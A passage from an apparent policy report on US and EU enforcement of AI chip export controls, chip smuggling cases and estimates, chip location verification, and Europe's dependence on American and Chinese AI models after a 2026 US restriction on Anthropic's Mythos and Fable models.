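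EU law doesn't stop a Munich fund from buying a stake in a Hangzhou laboratory, as long as the fund sends no controlled technology with the money. An American partner at the fund already can't direct the deal if US rules would prohibit an American from making it. Under the Treasury's proposal, American executives at foreign companies would also have to report any notifiable deal they knowingly direct.

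## Who enforces these rules, and what have they achieved?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has about 300 positions for enforcing US export controls worldwide. In the EU, national governments enforce the common export list, while the Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. US prosecutors have charged 17 people with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, but hundreds of thousands of AI chips have probably reached China illegally. It is much harder to establish how much the controls have slowed Chinese AI.

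### Three hundred positions for the whole world

BIS's enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026. Kessler, who runs BIS, gave Congress these figures in July and asked for $301 million and 669 positions for 2027 (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). Kessler said investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle, and that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". A tenfold increase would mean about 3,000 positions, more than four times the administration's request.

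BIS also relies on officials abroad for end-use checks, in which an officer visits a buyer to see whether the goods are there and how they are being used. It had 12 export control officers overseas in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A year later, Kessler put the number of enforcement officials abroad at 25 and wanted 65.

Congress has not yet provided the money. The administration wants $450 million for the whole of BIS, up from $235 million, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The year before, it asked for $303 million (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission*, 2025) and received much less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million for FY 2027. But the government is running on temporary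 funding that expires on 11 December, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to 19 March 2027. Agencies on temporary funding generally continue at the previous year's level, so BIS can't easily hire many people.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). That may be true for the government as a whole, but the fines go to the Treasury, so BIS would still depend on Congress for salaries. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had no long-term plan for the workforce it needs. BIS's funded positions grew from 403 to 585 between 2013 and 2024, but it used the most recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office on technology supply chains.

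### Enforcement in 27 countries, and one office in Brussels

European enforcement has no single budget or headcount to compare with these. In Germany, BAFA decides on licences, customs officers check shipments and investigate suspected violations, and public prosecutors bring cases. Other member states have their own arrangements. Unlike the US, the EU has no corps of export control officers abroad, so a licensing authority checking what happened to a chip in Nairobi depends on the buyer's paperwork, its country's embassy or a friendly intelligence service.

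The Commission's latest licensing figures are for 2024, before the EU listed AI chips, so they do not show how member states treat applications to export an H100.

The AI Office is also small, with a little over 125 staff in 2025, but its task is narrower than that of BIS. Only a few companies train models above 10^25 operations, and all of them know who their regulator is, whereas BIS has to find false declarations among a great many honest ones.

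### Fines, prison and blacklists

| | US export controls | EU export controls | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Longest prison term** | 20 years | Varies by member state | None |
| **Largest fine for a company** | Civil: about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, per violation. Criminal: $1 million per violation | Varies by member state | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
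| **Blacklist of foreign companies** | Entity List | None, apart from sanctions | None |

The EU Dual-Use Regulation requires only that penalties be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". In Germany, someone who deliberately exports a listed item without a licence faces up to five years in prison, or longer if they act for a foreign intelligence service or as part of a gang. The Dutch maximum is six years. A 2024 directive made national penalties more alike, but only for breaches of EU sanctions, so it covers illegal chip shipments to Russia but not to China.

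The Entity List names foreign organisations that cannot receive some or all items under the EAR without a US licence, which BIS usually refuses. A committee of officials from several departments can add a name by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one. For some listed companies, such as Huawei, the licence requirement also covers foreign-made goods produced with American technology. A listing can therefore cut a company off from suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea as well as the United States, without anyone having to prove a crime. The EU's Russia sanctions contain the closest European equivalent, a list of companies, some of them Chinese, that face tighter export restrictions for supporting Russia's military.

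American penalties have become much larger. Kessler said they totaled $16 million in 2024 and $324 million in 2025, and that by July 2026 BIS had already imposed twice the 2025 amount in administrative penalties. In the largest recent settlement, Applied Materials, an American maker of chip-manufacturing machines, agreed to pay $252 million over equipment that reached the Chinese chipmaker SMIC through South Korea. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, accepted a $95 million administrative penalty. The German company Bosch settled for $36 million after microelectronics and car software went to a company on the Entity List.

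But the administration overstates the contrast with its predecessor. The Justice Department's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) describes an eighteen-fold increase "over the Biden administration", while Kessler's figures compare 2025 only with 2024, an unusually quiet year. In 2023, under Biden, BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for sales to Huawei.

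Even a $252 million penalty is about three days' revenue for Applied Materials. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company of that size would be more than three times as large.

### Reasons, deadlines and judges

An American exporter who applies for a licence has some procedural protections. Officials normally have 90 days to decide or refer the case to the president. If BIS intends to refuse, it must give its reasons, as far as national security allows, and the applicant has 20 days to respond. The applicant can then appeal, but only within BIS. An "is informed" letter, like the one Anthropic received in June, bypasses most of these protections.

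Companies that are refused a license have little recourse in court, because the Export Control Reform Act excludes the ordinary grounds for reviewing an agency's decision. To overturn a refusal, a company has to show that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers under the statute, not just that it weighed the evidence badly or explained its decision poorly.

The textile company Changji Esquel tried the second argument after BIS put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. It argued that the Act let BIS list companies for threats to national security and foreign policy, but not for human-rights abuses. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The judges accepted that they could stop an agency that disregarded a clear statutory limit, but found none in the Act's broad language on foreign policy. A company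 challenging a chip control would probably face the same difficulty. The June order against Anthropic was more open to legal challenge than most, because the dispute was over whether an export had taken place.

BIS must offer a company that contests the charges a hearing before an administrative law judge before imposing a civil penalty, and someone facing prison has the right to a jury. A company therefore has a better chance of contesting a $400,000 fine than a listing that could destroy its business.

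In the EU, an exporter can challenge the refusal of an export licence in the national courts. A German company first objects to BAFA, the licensing authority, and can then sue in an administrative court, where BAFA has to defend its reasoning. Judges can examine the decision itself, but they tend to leave governments wide discretion over foreign policy, and a customer who needs the goods quickly may have bought elsewhere long before the hearing.

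The Commission acts more slowly than the Commerce Department because the AI Act gives model providers rights to a hearing and an appeal. But the Commerce Department is faster only at issuing restrictions. To punish violations, US officials need evidence from several countries, and a case can take years.

### How the servers reached China

By 17 November 2026 US prosecutors had charged 17 people in six investigations into chip smuggling, according to the Justice Department. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes the common features: companies that looked legitimate, stops in Southeast Asia and relabelled goods.

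In one of the few cases with an outcome, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu pleaded guilty in October 2025. Prosecutors said the network around Hsu had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, and that workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

Most of the larger cases have not reached trial. On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server company, over exports worth more than $300 million (Justice Department, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). The servers allegedly went through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork (Uko, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, 2026). The servers contained A100 and H100 chips as well as RTX 4090 and 5090 gaming cards, according to *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on tracking chips.

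The biggest case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, an American manufacturer. In March 2026 prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other people with conspiring to divert servers to China (Justice Department, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case* (Viviani, 2026) puts the value at $2.5 billion. The defendants allegedly set up dummy servers so that inspectors would see the right number of machines after the real ones had left for China (The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China*, 2026). Liaw is awaiting trial.

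If the allegation is true, end-use checks have a weakness that more officers alone won't fix. An inspector counting racks in a warehouse may be looking at empty boxes, and can only find out by switching the machines on or reading the chips' identities.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented computing power to Chinese customers, has become the main test of American enforcement. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the same month. The Justice Department then took over the investigation.

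The circumstances of that transfer are disputed. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), Nvidia asked in August 2025 to meet one of the investigators and said that Kessler had allowed the contact. The staff declined, and Kessler told them to handle the matter "strictly by the book", according to an unnamed official cited in Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The same page attributes the pause in Commerce's work to a request from the Justice Department.

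Both accounts can be true. Civil investigators often step back when prosecutors open a criminal case, so the transfer doesn't by itself show that Nvidia influenced anyone. But Nvidia had approached the investigators while they were questioning it about its own sales, apparently believing that the head of their agency had given it permission.

On 19 November House Democrats, led by Gregory Meeks of the Foreign Affairs Committee, asked Lutnick for documents and answers by 1 December. As the minority, they can't issue subpoenas on their own. The Republican chairs of three House committees had already invited Jensen Huang to a closed briefing. BIS says it enforces the rules as written, and Nvidia says it consults officials as any American company would.

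On 8 December, prosecutors unsealed new charges in the Super Micro case, accusing Shuwei Shao, a Chinese citizen, of using front companies to hide orders for Megaspeed and for customers in China. The Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) adds that some of those customers had ties to the Chinese military. Shao is a fugitive. Megaspeed, which is not among the three defendants, denies wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

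The new charges make it hard to argue that officials suppressed the case, but they do not show whether anyone delayed it. The first public charges involving Megaspeed came more than two years after the investigation began. According to *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026), the company was still not on the Entity List on 17 November, although BIS needs far less evidence to list a company than prosecutors need to convict one. Singapore's government, which asked for American help in September 2025, has complained of receiving "limited information or assistance".

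### Is there a European case?

No EU member state appears to have prosecuted anyone for smuggling AI chips to China. The EU has controlled these chips for only about a year. The smugglers in the American cases also had little reason to use Europe, because Malaysia and Singapore were closer to China and buyers there did not need a US licence for most purchases until November 2026.

The most similar European cases concern Russia. In July 2025 a court in Rotterdam sentenced a former employee of ASML and the Dutch chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing chip technology to Russia. German courts have jailed people for exporting electronics for use in Russian drones. These cases show that European prosecutors can pursue technology exports when sanctions clearly forbid them. However, they involved far smaller sums than the Super Micro case, and a breach of a ban on trade with Russia is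 easier to prove than the misuse of a sale that was lawful on paper. US authorities imposed the penalty on Bosch, a German company, for diversion.

### How many chips get through?

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate their number from the traces that smugglers leave. To compare different chip models, they convert the counts into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* converts each chip by dividing its peak speed with 8-bit numbers by an H100's.

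The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Among listings that stated the seller's stock, those for servers averaged about 1,200 processors and those for separate cards about 400, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s. Sellers can exaggerate, and two may advertise the same goods. CNAS combined these figures with press reports to produce a median estimate of 140,000 chips for 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

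The Financial Times used sales contracts, company documents and interviews to estimate that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached China in three months of 2025 (Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*).

The research group Epoch AI produced the most thorough estimate of chip smuggling to China. It found evidence in indictments and investigative reports of nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. After allowing for undetected smuggling, it estimated a median of 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total AI computing power. At the top of the range, China would have smuggled more than it bought legally and made at home combined.

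Trade statistics provide a partial check on smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would explain the $3.2 billion gap, since an exporter hiding a shipment from the Malaysian authorities might still declare it on arrival in China. But countries also classify goods differently and often leave goods in transit out of their export figures, which could explain some of the gap.

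All these methods can miss careful smugglers, and the first two may count the same chips twice. But the lower end of Epoch AI's range is based mostly on documented cases, so anyone who claims that smuggling is negligible would have to account for them.

### What do three months prove?

On 3 December 2026 Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October Epoch AI had put open-weight models six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. Senators pressing for tighter controls cited a gap of six to nine months for Chinese frontier AI in general, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

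Critics of the controls can argue that four years of restrictions have given the United States only a three-month lead, either because Chinese engineers have learned to do without the best chips or because they get enough of them anyway. Supporters can answer that China has excellent researchers, plentiful electricity and a government that wants to win, so without the controls it might have caught up or moved ahead. In that case, a three-month lead would be a success. The two sides disagree about what would have happened if Chinese companies had been able to buy chips freely since 2022, which no benchmark measures.

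The gap also reflects many factors other than chips. Chinese laboratories save computing power by distilling American models. American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the real gap is larger than the one between public models. A company's decision to publish its weights matters as much as its hardware. Raschka calculated that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind, further than Kimi, although Amazon can buy all the Nvidia chips it can afford.

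Timing also makes the controls' effect hard to measure. Laboratories trained today's models on chips that they bought or rented over several years, under rules that changed almost every year and always let some restricted chips through. The November rule on remote access can't have affected a benchmark score in early December. Legal sales will make the effect even harder to isolate. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the January policy on the H200 could permit exports of up to a million chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all chips smuggled through 2025, though actual deliveries have been far lower.

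The amount of computing power China has is better evidence of the controls' effect, because computing power is what they restrict. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world total of about 22 million. China's legal purchases and domestic production add roughly 1.2 million on the same figures. China therefore has between 8% and 9% of the world's AI computing power, not counting what its companies rent abroad. That is a very small share for the world's second-largest economy, which has several of the best AI laboratories.

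Chinese authorities caused some of the shortage themselves by discouraging purchases of the H20 and rationing the H200. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. The controls have probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, which limits how many experiments a laboratory can run and how many customers it can serve. They have not stopped Chinese companies from building models close to the frontier.

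### Checking where a chip is

A seller's export licence depends on promises about where a chip will go and who will use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that the controls assume those promises can be verified after the sale but provide no way to do it. In the American smuggling cases, investigators reconstructed the chips' route from shipping and payment records months or years later.

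One proposal is to check a chip's location by timing its replies to a trusted server nearby. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply within one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip's owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer because the signal can't travel faster than light.

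The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to include a form of location verification in controlled chips and to report signs of diversion to BIS. A House committee passed it in March 2026, according to the references in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Nvidia has built location software, but customers choose whether to install it, so it is more useful to honest data centres than as a deterrent to smugglers. *5G CATS* proposes authorising chips over the 5G mobile network instead.

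Chip makers worry that built-in controls would reduce trust in their products. Nvidia has said its chips have no "kill switches" and shouldn't, because hackers could exploit any hidden control. China's internet regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over supposed backdoors in the H20, and buyers elsewhere might also prefer chips that don't send information to the US government. Supporters reply that a timing test is much less intrusive than a remote off switch and need not reveal what the chip is computing. That is technically right, but foreign customers would have to trust the manufacturer that the chip does nothing more, and a government that has obtained the timing test might later ask for the off switch.

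A smuggler could also try to extract the key and put it in a device that stays in Malaysia, or disconnect the chip from the internet. A chip that stopped responding would be suspicious, but the cause could also be a power cut or a secure facility with no outside connection, so someone would have to investigate, which again requires officers abroad. Older chips already in circulation may lack the hardware for a secure test, and a software update takes effect only if the owner installs it.

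A location check also can't identify the customer, so it wouldn't reveal that a Chinese company was renting a genuine server in Johor through a reseller. It would have helped to expose dummy servers in a warehouse, because an empty server case can't produce the signature the check requires.

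## How secure is Europe's access to American chips and models?

A company in the EU can usually buy American AI chips without a US licence, and it can use the same public models as an American company. But no binding agreement appears to guarantee either. In January 2025 the US government planned to ration advanced chips to 17 of the 27 member states, and in June 2026 a US order cut off every European user from two of the best models within hours.

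### Ten member states in the top tier, seventeen under caps

The AI Diffusion Rule would have let 18 close partners of the United States buy upper-band chips almost freely. Ten of them were EU members: Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists the other 17 members, which would have faced limits. They were the eleven central and eastern European countries that have joined the EU since 2004, such as Poland and Estonia, together with Portugal, Greece, Austria, Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus.

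This division didn't match Country Group A:5, the existing US list of closest partners, which includes all 17 capped countries except Cyprus and Malta. It didn't match NATO membership either, since Poland and the Baltic states faced caps while neutral Ireland did not. Each capped country had the same basic allowance, about 50,000 H100s over three years, regardless of its size.

The Commission objected the same day. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners for technology and trade criticised limits on "selected EU Member States and their companies" and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk. The *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania*, published by the Lithuanian Foreign Ministry, warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single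 Market". Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint in a question to the Commission.

Under the American rule, a dealer in Berlin would have needed US permission to send a large order of H100s to Warsaw, although EU law treats the sale as taking place within a single market. The exemption for close partners also depended on where the buyer was headquartered, so a Polish company building a data centre in Munich would not have qualified.

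*U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), a paper from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, predicted that the restrictions would have little effect on Poland at first but could later threaten its ability to develop advanced models. The Commission was then planning AI gigafactories, computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Poland's whole allowance would have covered only about 22,000 B200 chips, so a gigafactory there would have depended on BIS vetting its operator.

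The caps never took effect, and BIS removed them from the regulations in a November 2026 rule. But restrictions could quickly return in another form. In the same rule, BIS put Singapore and four other countries under a licence requirement within days, citing the risk of diversion. An EU member state that became a smuggling route could presumably receive the same treatment.

### The American AI Exports Program

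The Trump administration has also tried to sell its partners more American AI. Executive Order 14320 set up the American AI Exports Program, through which the Commerce Department promotes complete packages of American technology. According to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026), a package includes AI hardware, data-centre storage, models, cybersecurity and applications. The program excludes Chinese companies and technology, so a consortium could not build its package around Alibaba's Qwen.

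American companies had from 1 April to 30 June 2026 to form consortia and apply to the US Department of Commerce. If the department designates a consortium's package, US officials promote it abroad. Pillsbury explains that the consortium may also get faster reviews of its export licences and referrals for federal financing. The department's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reported 78 applications on 6 July. It isn't clear whether any consortium includes a European company.

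The financing probably matters more to an EU buyer than the faster licensing, since most chips bound for the EU don't need a licence. The benefits also go to the seller, and the published terms that the two law firms describe don't guarantee the buyer that a model in its package will stay available.

In June, the US government was promoting American models abroad while blocking foreigners' access to two of them. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) describes "on the fly" decisions about access to advanced models as an obstacle to exports. In the same week, the State Department expanded Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on chip and AI supply chains.

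### ENISA's wait for Mythos

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, wanted Anthropic's Mythos models because they are unusually good at finding flaws in software, so defenders can use them to fix flaws before attackers find them. Anthropic first offered an early version, Mythos Preview, to about 200 organisations, including the US government, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that the model found thousands of vulnerabilities for them.

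The EU negotiated for about five months for access to Claude Mythos 5, according to the title of BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic promised ENISA access to the model in early June, but the US order intervened days later. Accounts differ on whether ENISA had begun to use a Mythos model by then. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) in one passage describes the access as still under discussion and in another lists ENISA among the users who lost it.

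Constantin names two early users that kept Mythos Preview, both American companies: Dragos, which protects industrial systems, and Cisco, which makes network equipment. They probably kept it because Commerce Secretary Lutnick named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in his letter. When the Commerce Department partly relaxed the order on 26 June, it restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations.

By then the Commission was talking to the White House as well as to Anthropic. It had little reason to expect a special arrangement. The Next Web reports that Britain, a close intelligence partner of the US that already had access to Mythos, had asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance".

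The US dropped the order for everyone on 30 June, but ENISA had to wait another ten weeks for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 10 September Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that the agency had access to the model "and is now testing it" (The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026)). OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. ENISA still had no access to Anthropic's newer Mythos 5.1, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026).

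The licence requirement therefore accounts for only 18 days of a five-month negotiation. Anthropic decides which organisations may use Mythos, and it had chosen mostly American ones. The US government may also have informally influenced the choice, since the June executive order on testing lets officials and developers jointly choose a new model's first partners. Lifting an export control doesn't oblige a company to serve European customers.

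### Was it a kill switch?

European politicians saw the June order as a warning about dependence. Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the order to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said that others could unplug any infrastructure they controlled (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

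The Commission was more restrained. Regnier said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the security of frontier models a shared challenge. He also said the order was another reason for Europe to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*.

Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, rejects the idea that Washington deliberately used a kill switch against Europe. In *The Anthropic episode*, he allows that the order may have been either a legitimate or a disproportionate response to a security problem. The facts mostly support his reading of the government's motives, since the letter covered foreigners of every nationality, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, and Americans lost access too.

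But a European hospital that relies on an American model has the same problem whether or not the US government meant to harm it. The first partial restoration distinguished between American organisations and everyone else, so Regnier's point about discrimination fits that step better than the original order, which treated all foreign countries alike.

### What the EU has proposed

The Commission had published its main plan, the European Technological Sovereignty Package, on 3 June, nine days before the order. The package contains two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act. It aims for €422 billion of investment over a decade in chips, data centres, cloud services, AI and open-source software, though the Commission had not yet confirmed where the money would come from.

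The Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Nolan reports that it would also apply a strong European sovereignty standard to about 10% of cloud contracts, leaving the rest open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, an economist who campaigns for European technology, called the package "very feeble" and said the Commission had weakened it under American pressure.

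A European cloud would not have kept Fable 5 running in June, because the order applied to the model wherever it was hosted. The proposed law would help secure access to models if the cloud ran a European model or one with published weights.

The plans for gigafactories have changed several times. On 13 November, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said Europe planned seven for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). She said the EU would need at least €500 billion for its wider goal of technological sovereignty.

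| Measure | What it provides for access to models | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips Act 2.0 | Nothing directly; supports European chip production | Proposal; needs Parliament and Council approval |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | More computing power on which to run models | Proposal; needs Parliament and Council approval |
| Action plan on cybersecurity and AI, July 2026 | At most, access that companies agree to give | Policy document; binds no model provider |
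| AI gigafactories | Computing power for European developers | Planned; the Council amended the EU's supercomputing regulation in early 2026 to allow them |
| ENISA's testing of Mythos 5 | One agency, one version of the model | Arrangement with Anthropic |
| AI Act, Article 92 | Access for the Commission to evaluate a model | In force; enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

Article 92 is the only one of these that lets an EU body demand access to a model, and the Commission can't use it to obtain a model for defending hospitals and power grids.

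### Are the substitutes good enough?

Europe might not need secure access to every American model. Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe, argues in *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (AI Frontiers, 2026) that other models could do most of the work Europeans would have given Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and open-weight models that were only months behind remained available. European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration or critical infrastructure. Shamir therefore expected the economic damage to be modest unless the restrictions lasted and the alternatives fell much further behind.

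Events so far support this view. Shamir predicted on 19 June that the US would probably restore access, and it did within two weeks. The German Marshall Fund also notes that Chinese alternatives can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does. However, the 18-day cut-off was too short to show what a long one would cost, and there seems to be no estimate of what it cost European companies.

GPT-5.5 is also a weak backup for a European company that uses Anthropic's models. The company could switch to it if Anthropic raised its prices or had a technical failure, but the Commerce Department could send OpenAI the same letter it sent Anthropic.

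Shamir makes an exception for cyber defence, where a second-best model may miss the flaw that an attacker finds. By contrast, Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, said of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were insufficient. But going without them would not keep them out of attackers' hands, and it would leave European defenders with fewer tools.

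The case for accepting dependence also weakens as companies use AI more. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, a German research centre, points out that a restriction on access during a diplomatic conflict could do serious economic damage once ordinary business processes depend on capable AI. Changing provider may take months for a firm that has built its claims handling around a particular model, compared with an afternoon for one that uses a chatbot to draft letters.

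### Chinese weights on European servers

A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own servers doesn't need a provider's permission to keep using it. The Chinese laboratory Z.ai used this as a selling point the day after the US order, when it released GLM-5.2 under a licence that allows almost any use. Lawfare reports that a day later the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model based on Alibaba's Qwen.

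Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. The gap was smaller on some tasks. Within a day of its release on 16 July, Kimi K3 had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched ranking for website programming, according to CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026).

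The open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes one byte, a European company would need at least 35 H100s to hold the model, or five servers with eight chips each. The company could therefore replace an American model with open weights, but it would probably still need American chips to run them.

The future supply of Chinese models is also uncertain. In July China's commerce ministry talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The main targets are top-ranked foundation models and advanced agents (DIGITIMES, *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents*, 2026).

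The draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not foreigners' use of hosted models through websites, apps or APIs. Technology that is already public would also remain outside the controls, and licensing would be simpler for exporters of open-source technology (AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026)). The consultation closed on 15 November.

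In June the US stopped foreigners from using hosted models, but it has no dedicated control on weights. China's proposal would do almost the opposite, leaving hosted access alone but possibly requiring a licence before a developer publishes the weights of its next frontier model. A European company that replaced Claude with a downloaded Chinese model would avoid the risk of the US cutting off its access, but it might be unable to download the next version if Beijing refused a licence.

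CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, by Vivek Chilukuri, says the draft may be a turn away from China's long support for open-weight models. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues instead that Beijing isn't cutting off open models now but is making clear that it can. The draft's text fits the second reading better, because it exempts what is already public and makes open-source licensing easier.

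But the government can still refuse a simplified licence. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, expect China to release basic models freely, review frontier ones for security and keep the most sensitive for domestic use. If they are right, Europeans would keep getting good Chinese models but not the best ones. China would probably withhold the models most useful for finding software flaws.

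A downloaded model can't be withdrawn, so open weights protect Europe well against a sudden cut-off, but less well against falling behind. A company that downloaded Kimi K3 in July can keep using it for years, but its competitors will be using better models by then. Users can also easily remove an open model's safeguards, so a model that helps ENISA is equally available to criminals.

### A European model

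Europe's most direct answer is to build its own models. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, argues that a kill switch is "no longer a hypothesis". The Council wants Europe to develop frontier models, attract engineers from abroad, create demand for European products and add computing power without all of it going to American companies.

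Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich has called for an "Airbus moment", a joint European investment in models, chip design and efficient computing. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen wants several European providers, arguing that nobody should count on companies to keep publishing their model weights. China's draft controls have since made his warning more persuasive.

Europe has one well-known candidate, the French company Mistral, which was reportedly in talks in June to raise $3.5 billion. Geiping says Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, and that even a new European laboratory would lack large data centres and enough electricity.

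If Europe found all €422 billion in the Sovereignty Package, it would invest about €42 billion a year, only part of it in AI. By comparison, Shamir put Meta's 2026 capital spending at $125 billion, and the company has since raised its plans to as much as $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Even so, Shamir judged in June that Meta's models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

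Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford favours developing smaller models that need less electricity and fewer chips. She questions whether a few percentage points of capability justify the cost of a race. Her approach is affordable and suits most office work, but it doesn't help ENISA, which is interested in Mythos because it finds flaws that weaker models miss.

A European model would still run mostly on American-designed chips, which US export law covers wherever they are made. If the US refused to sell Europe the next generation of chips, however, the existing ones would keep working and European companies would have time to adjust. Access to a hosted American model, by contrast, can end the same day it is restricted. Even a European model somewhat behind the frontier would therefore make Europe more secure, though not independent.

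### Bargaining for access

Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doesn't think Europe can compete with models like Mythos. He proposes that Europe secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by credible trade threats. Shamir wants Europe to invest in its own models too, but likewise sees computing power as Europe's best source of leverage.

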